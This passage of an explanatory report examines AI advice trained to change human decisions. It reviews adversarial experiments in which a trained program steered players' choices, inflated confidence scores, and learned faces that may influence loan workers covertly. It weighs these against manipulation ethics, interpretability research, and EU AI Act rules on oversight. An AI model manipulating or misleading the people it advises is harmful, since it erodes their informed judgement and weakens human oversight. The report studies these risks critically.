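Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested how far this kind of training can influence people's choices. They recorded how people played simple games under normal conditions and fitted a small neural network to predict their choices. They then trained a second program, which they call an adversary, to make that network behave in particular ways. New participants then played against the adversary.

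In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face whenever a choice earned them a cent. The adversary had to make them prefer a target square while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each square. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time.

In another game, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about the individual player. The 139 participants made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

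In the last game, which was about trust, the participant received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could hand some of it to a partner. The researchers tripled that amount, and the partner decided how much to give back. One partner, trained to earn as much as possible, played 209 people and earned significantly more than a partner that chose its repayments at random. Another, trained to leave both players with equal totals, played 155 people and produced a significantly smaller gap in earnings than either of the other partners.

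The researchers trained the greedy and fair partners using the same human model and training method, changing only what they rewarded. Dezfouli and colleagues say their framework can also be used for cooperative purposes, and suggest that it could help people detect and avoid flawed choices.

The networks that predicted people's choices had at most ten internal units. Their data came from ordinary play, so the researchers could train an adversary without first trying to manipulate anyone. A company that records how customers respond to its advice would have similar data. However, the human model had to resemble people. In simulations of the squares game, an adversary trained on the human model got that model to choose the target 76.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for an adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm.

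Professionals may be harder to steer than these players, who had no prior opinion about the squares and no outside facts to check. The adversary also controlled the rewards, while an adviser usually controls only what a person sees. A loan officer can read the application, form her own view and eventually learn what happened to the loans she approved. But she might use the same system for years, giving its developers far more data about her than these short games provided.

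### Four questions to ask about an influence

All advice influences people, so a designer needs a way to tell acceptable influence from manipulation. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. They consider the damage to her autonomy deeper than any financial loss. By this definition, advice could manipulate someone even if it led her to the right decision.

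*Online Manipulation* (2019), a longer paper by the same philosophers, separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. A system that visibly removes some of a doctor's options comes closer to coercing her than to manipulating her, because she knows what it has done even though she can't prevent it.

On a rival account, manipulation need not be hidden. It is careless influence, where the influencer doesn't care whether the method gives the person good reasons for what she does. Training advice with the decision loss fits this description, because the loss depends only on her action and not on her reasons. If this account is right, telling people about the training would not be enough to make the advice acceptable.

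Hilgard and colleagues refer designers to the ethics of persuasive technology, meaning software built to change what people think or do. In a 1999 article they cite, Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander propose that designers should not misinform people, should usually disclose their methods, and should never persuade others of something they would not agree to be persuaded of themselves.

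Together, these ideas suggest four practical questions:

- Does the person know about the influence and its purpose?
- Is what she sees true?
- Could she resist it?
- Would she endorse it once she learned how it works?

The table gives rough answers for the versions that researchers have tested. A different design could change some of them.

| Method | Does she know? | Is it true? | Could she resist? | Would she endorse it? |
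|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned faces | Partly: workers knew the face stood for a computer assistant, but not what its expressions meant | A face makes no definite claim | Doubtful, because people react to faces automatically | Unknown |
| Exaggerated confidence | No | No | Only by distrusting every number | Doubtful |
| Coarsened scores | Yes | Yes, but with less detail | Yes | Mixed, judging by what loan specialists chose |
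| Narrowed options | Yes, she can see the limits | The set sometimes leaves out the right answer | No | Unknown |
| Tips | She knows the rule, but not where it came from | Yes, in the kitchen where players used it | Yes | Probably, since more players adopted it over time |
| Adaptive help | She sees the help, but not why the software chose it | Usually, though a true explanation can still mislead | Yes | Depends partly on who set the goal |

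Disclosure is the most useful of these tests because an experiment can check it. Researchers could tell half the participants exactly how they had trained the advice, then see whether it still worked. Exaggerated confidence would probably fail, because someone who knew the formula could convert a displayed 92% back to 80% and would be no better off than with the original number. "Above 50%" would probably still work, because the specialist already knows that the message leaves out the exact score. No experiment on these methods seems to have fully tested this. The closest was the small kitchen trial, in which telling players that an AI had produced the tip made no clear difference to how many followed it.

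Testing whether people could resist an influence is harder, since they may not notice it. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that altering images with the help of neural networks can change how people classify them, although it affects machines far more. Training a picture on people's reactions could therefore, in principle, find details that affect them without their knowing. No evidence shows that the loan faces contained such details, but nobody appears to have looked.

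The best evidence on endorsement comes from the loan specialists. The message that made their decisions most accurate was less popular with them than the exact score. They might have chosen differently if they had seen the results first, so a designer could show people how each kind of advice affects accuracy and then let them choose.

### What each method leaves to the person

The next table applies the three parts of agency to the same methods.

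| Method | Final say | Understanding | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned faces | Kept | Low, because workers had no key to the expressions | No data |
| Exaggerated confidence | Kept, but she decides on false information | Reduced, because 92% no longer means 92% | No data |
| Coarsened scores | Kept | The message is clear but less detailed | No data |
| Narrowed options | Only among the options left, and sometimes there is only one | She can't tell why an option is missing | No data |
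| Tips | Kept | High, because she can test the rule herself | Better play in the same kitchen |
| Adaptive help | Kept | Better when the help includes a good explanation | No reliable gain over ordinary help |

Only one of these methods restricts the person's final decision, so a company could truthfully claim that people remain in charge under almost any of them. That claim means little if the person is relying on false information or doesn't understand the advice.

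The lack of data on skill is a bigger problem. Harvard SEAS describes a cycle in which people who over-rely on AI learn less about the subject, and so rely on AI even more. A system trained only on current decisions could make this worse without its score changing. Designers can measure skill by sometimes asking people to decide without help, as the exercise experiments did, but they would need to keep doing this for months or years.

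Krzysztof Gajos, who worked on those experiments, thinks designers can go further and include psychological needs in the training objective. He told Harvard SEAS that "we can optimize for human happiness". How designers measure those needs matters, because if they trained advice on whether people felt in control, the advice that scored highest might be advice that influenced people without their noticing, as the loan faces may have done. How accurately people decide without help is a safer measure, because feeling independent isn't enough to make someone do the task well.

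### A picture that works but is hard to explain

Training selects a representation because people decide well with it, which doesn't require anyone to know what it means. When Hilgard and colleagues tried to recover the loan details from their faces, they found "a complex pattern":

- Trustworthiness helped to predict every loan detail, while anger played almost no part.
- Happiness and sadness were not opposites. Happiness was linked to the length of the loan and sadness to the interest rate.
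- The face's apparent age was almost the only feature linked to how long the applicant had been employed.
- More than half of the facial features carried some information about income.
- The faces carried virtually no information about the applicant's debts relative to income.

The last point would be valuable to a loan officer, who could check debts herself if she knew that the face did not reflect them. The workers had no such guide, and even with one they would have struggled to separate the sadness caused by the interest rate from the happiness caused by the length of the loan. Hilgard and colleagues had hoped that designing systems around people would also make the systems more transparent, but they acknowledge that this may not always happen.

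Requiring a readable picture could make decisions worse. Let Γ be all the displays that training could produce, R the smaller set whose meaning a designer can explain, and L the decision loss. Then

min over γ in R of L(γ) ≥ min over γ in Γ of L(γ)

because every display in R is also in Γ. The best readable display can at most equal the best display overall. In the experiment with Xs and Os, there was no conflict, since the most effective view was also the easiest to understand. With the loan faces, the difference could be large or zero, because nobody compared them with a face that had a simple, stated meaning.

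The inequality assumes that people's habits stay the same and that future cases resemble past ones. If they don't, the readable display may do better in practice. Suppose a recession makes income a poor guide to repayment. An officer who knows that a face's smile stands for income can start to give the smile less weight, while an officer who has only learned to trust a certain kind of face can't tell what has gone wrong. Training on old cases doesn't take this advantage into account.

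Hilgard and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that making a model more interpretable can leave people worse at spotting its errors. Developers could train one version that must be interpretable and one without that requirement, then compare the decisions people make with each. If people decide nearly as well with the interpretable version, it is the better choice, because users and inspectors can check it.

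### Whether people want to adjust advice

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. Letting people make even slight changes was enough, and allowing larger ones made little further difference.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated the test with 180 people and also varied whether they could see how the model worked.

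| What participants could do | Chose to rely on the model |
|---|---|
| Adjust its predictions within a limit | 73.9% |
| Not adjust them | 51.1% |
| See how it worked | 63.9% |
| Not see how it worked | 60.2% |

When people decide whether to use a model, they seem to care more about having some control over it than about understanding it. Being able to adjust the predictions made a clear difference to that decision. Seeing how the model worked did not have a significant effect, although the researchers had expected it to.

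Findings from business forecasting are similar. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that people who can choose the forecasting model may be more satisfied and make fewer changes to its forecasts afterwards. They are often good at avoiding the worst model, though they don't always choose the best. The paper also cites a review that lists a lack of perceived control as one of five main causes of algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to use algorithms even when the algorithms outperform them.

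A designer can easily make people feel in control while giving them little real control. Suppose a loan officer can move the machine's estimate by 2 percentage points, but must approve any loan above 50% and refuse the rest. When the estimate is 20%, she can raise it to 22%, but she still has to refuse the loan. If being able to adjust the estimate makes her more willing to accept the system, the designer has gained her cooperation while leaving nearly every decision unchanged. To show that an adjustment gives people real control, a designer should report how often it could have changed the decision and how often it did.

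Letting people adjust a machine's forecast within limits also narrows their options, since they can choose only forecasts close enough to the machine's. The results therefore suggest that people may accept narrowed options more readily than full automation. But the results measure willingness to use a model, and greater freedom can lower accuracy, as it did in the photograph experiment.

### What EU law forbids and requires

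The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that a case must meet four conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to, or do, appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
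4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Fines can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

Under the guidelines, manipulation can count even if nobody intended it, for example when a system learns manipulative techniques because they get better human feedback. There is an exception for incidental manipulation if the developer has taken suitable precautions. A developer who trained advice on a human model would find it hard to use this exception, because the training was meant to change people's decisions.

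The condition about harm excludes many other cases from the ban. According to the guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking falls outside it, because the chatbot is not likely to cause significant harm. If a system improved decisions by exaggerating its confidence, that would probably be legal under this rule too, although a borrower who lost a loan because of it might argue otherwise. The broker's system would be much more likely to break the law if it pushed officers to approve loans that people couldn't afford. The ban therefore separates the two targets that the training method treats alike, but it does so by their consequences, so it doesn't cover hidden influence that does no serious harm.

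Unlike the AI Act's ban, EU consumer law prohibits misleading commercial practices without requiring significant harm. A shopping chatbot could therefore break consumer law even if the loss it caused was too small for the AI Act's ban to apply. According to the guidelines, accurate information can also be misleading under consumer law if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision.

The rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems, including many used in employment, education, credit and medical devices. Article 14, as published by the European Commission, requires that overseers be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to interpret the output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to stop the system. Several of the methods would have difficulty meeting these requirements. An overseer can't correctly interpret a confidence score if she doesn't know that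 the developer has inflated it, and she may not be able to interpret a learned face at all. A system that restricts people to a set of options would probably have to let them enter an answer outside it, even if this made them less accurate on average.

The amendment that postponed these obligations took effect on 27 July 2026. Lawmakers delayed them mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates below come from the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and from a summary by the law firm Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

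| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Oversight of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Oversight of high-risk systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

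Other high-risk systems that are on the market before the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Retraining an adviser on new human decisions might count as such a change, depending on how much it altered the design.

Even when the oversight rules apply, they may not ensure good judgement. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, by focusing on developers, the law doesn't deal adequately with the design and working conditions that lead people to over-rely on a machine. Zana Buçinca, who led the exercise experiments, warns that a poorly designed interaction can undermine human oversight. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to check whether overseers could still do the task well without the machine.
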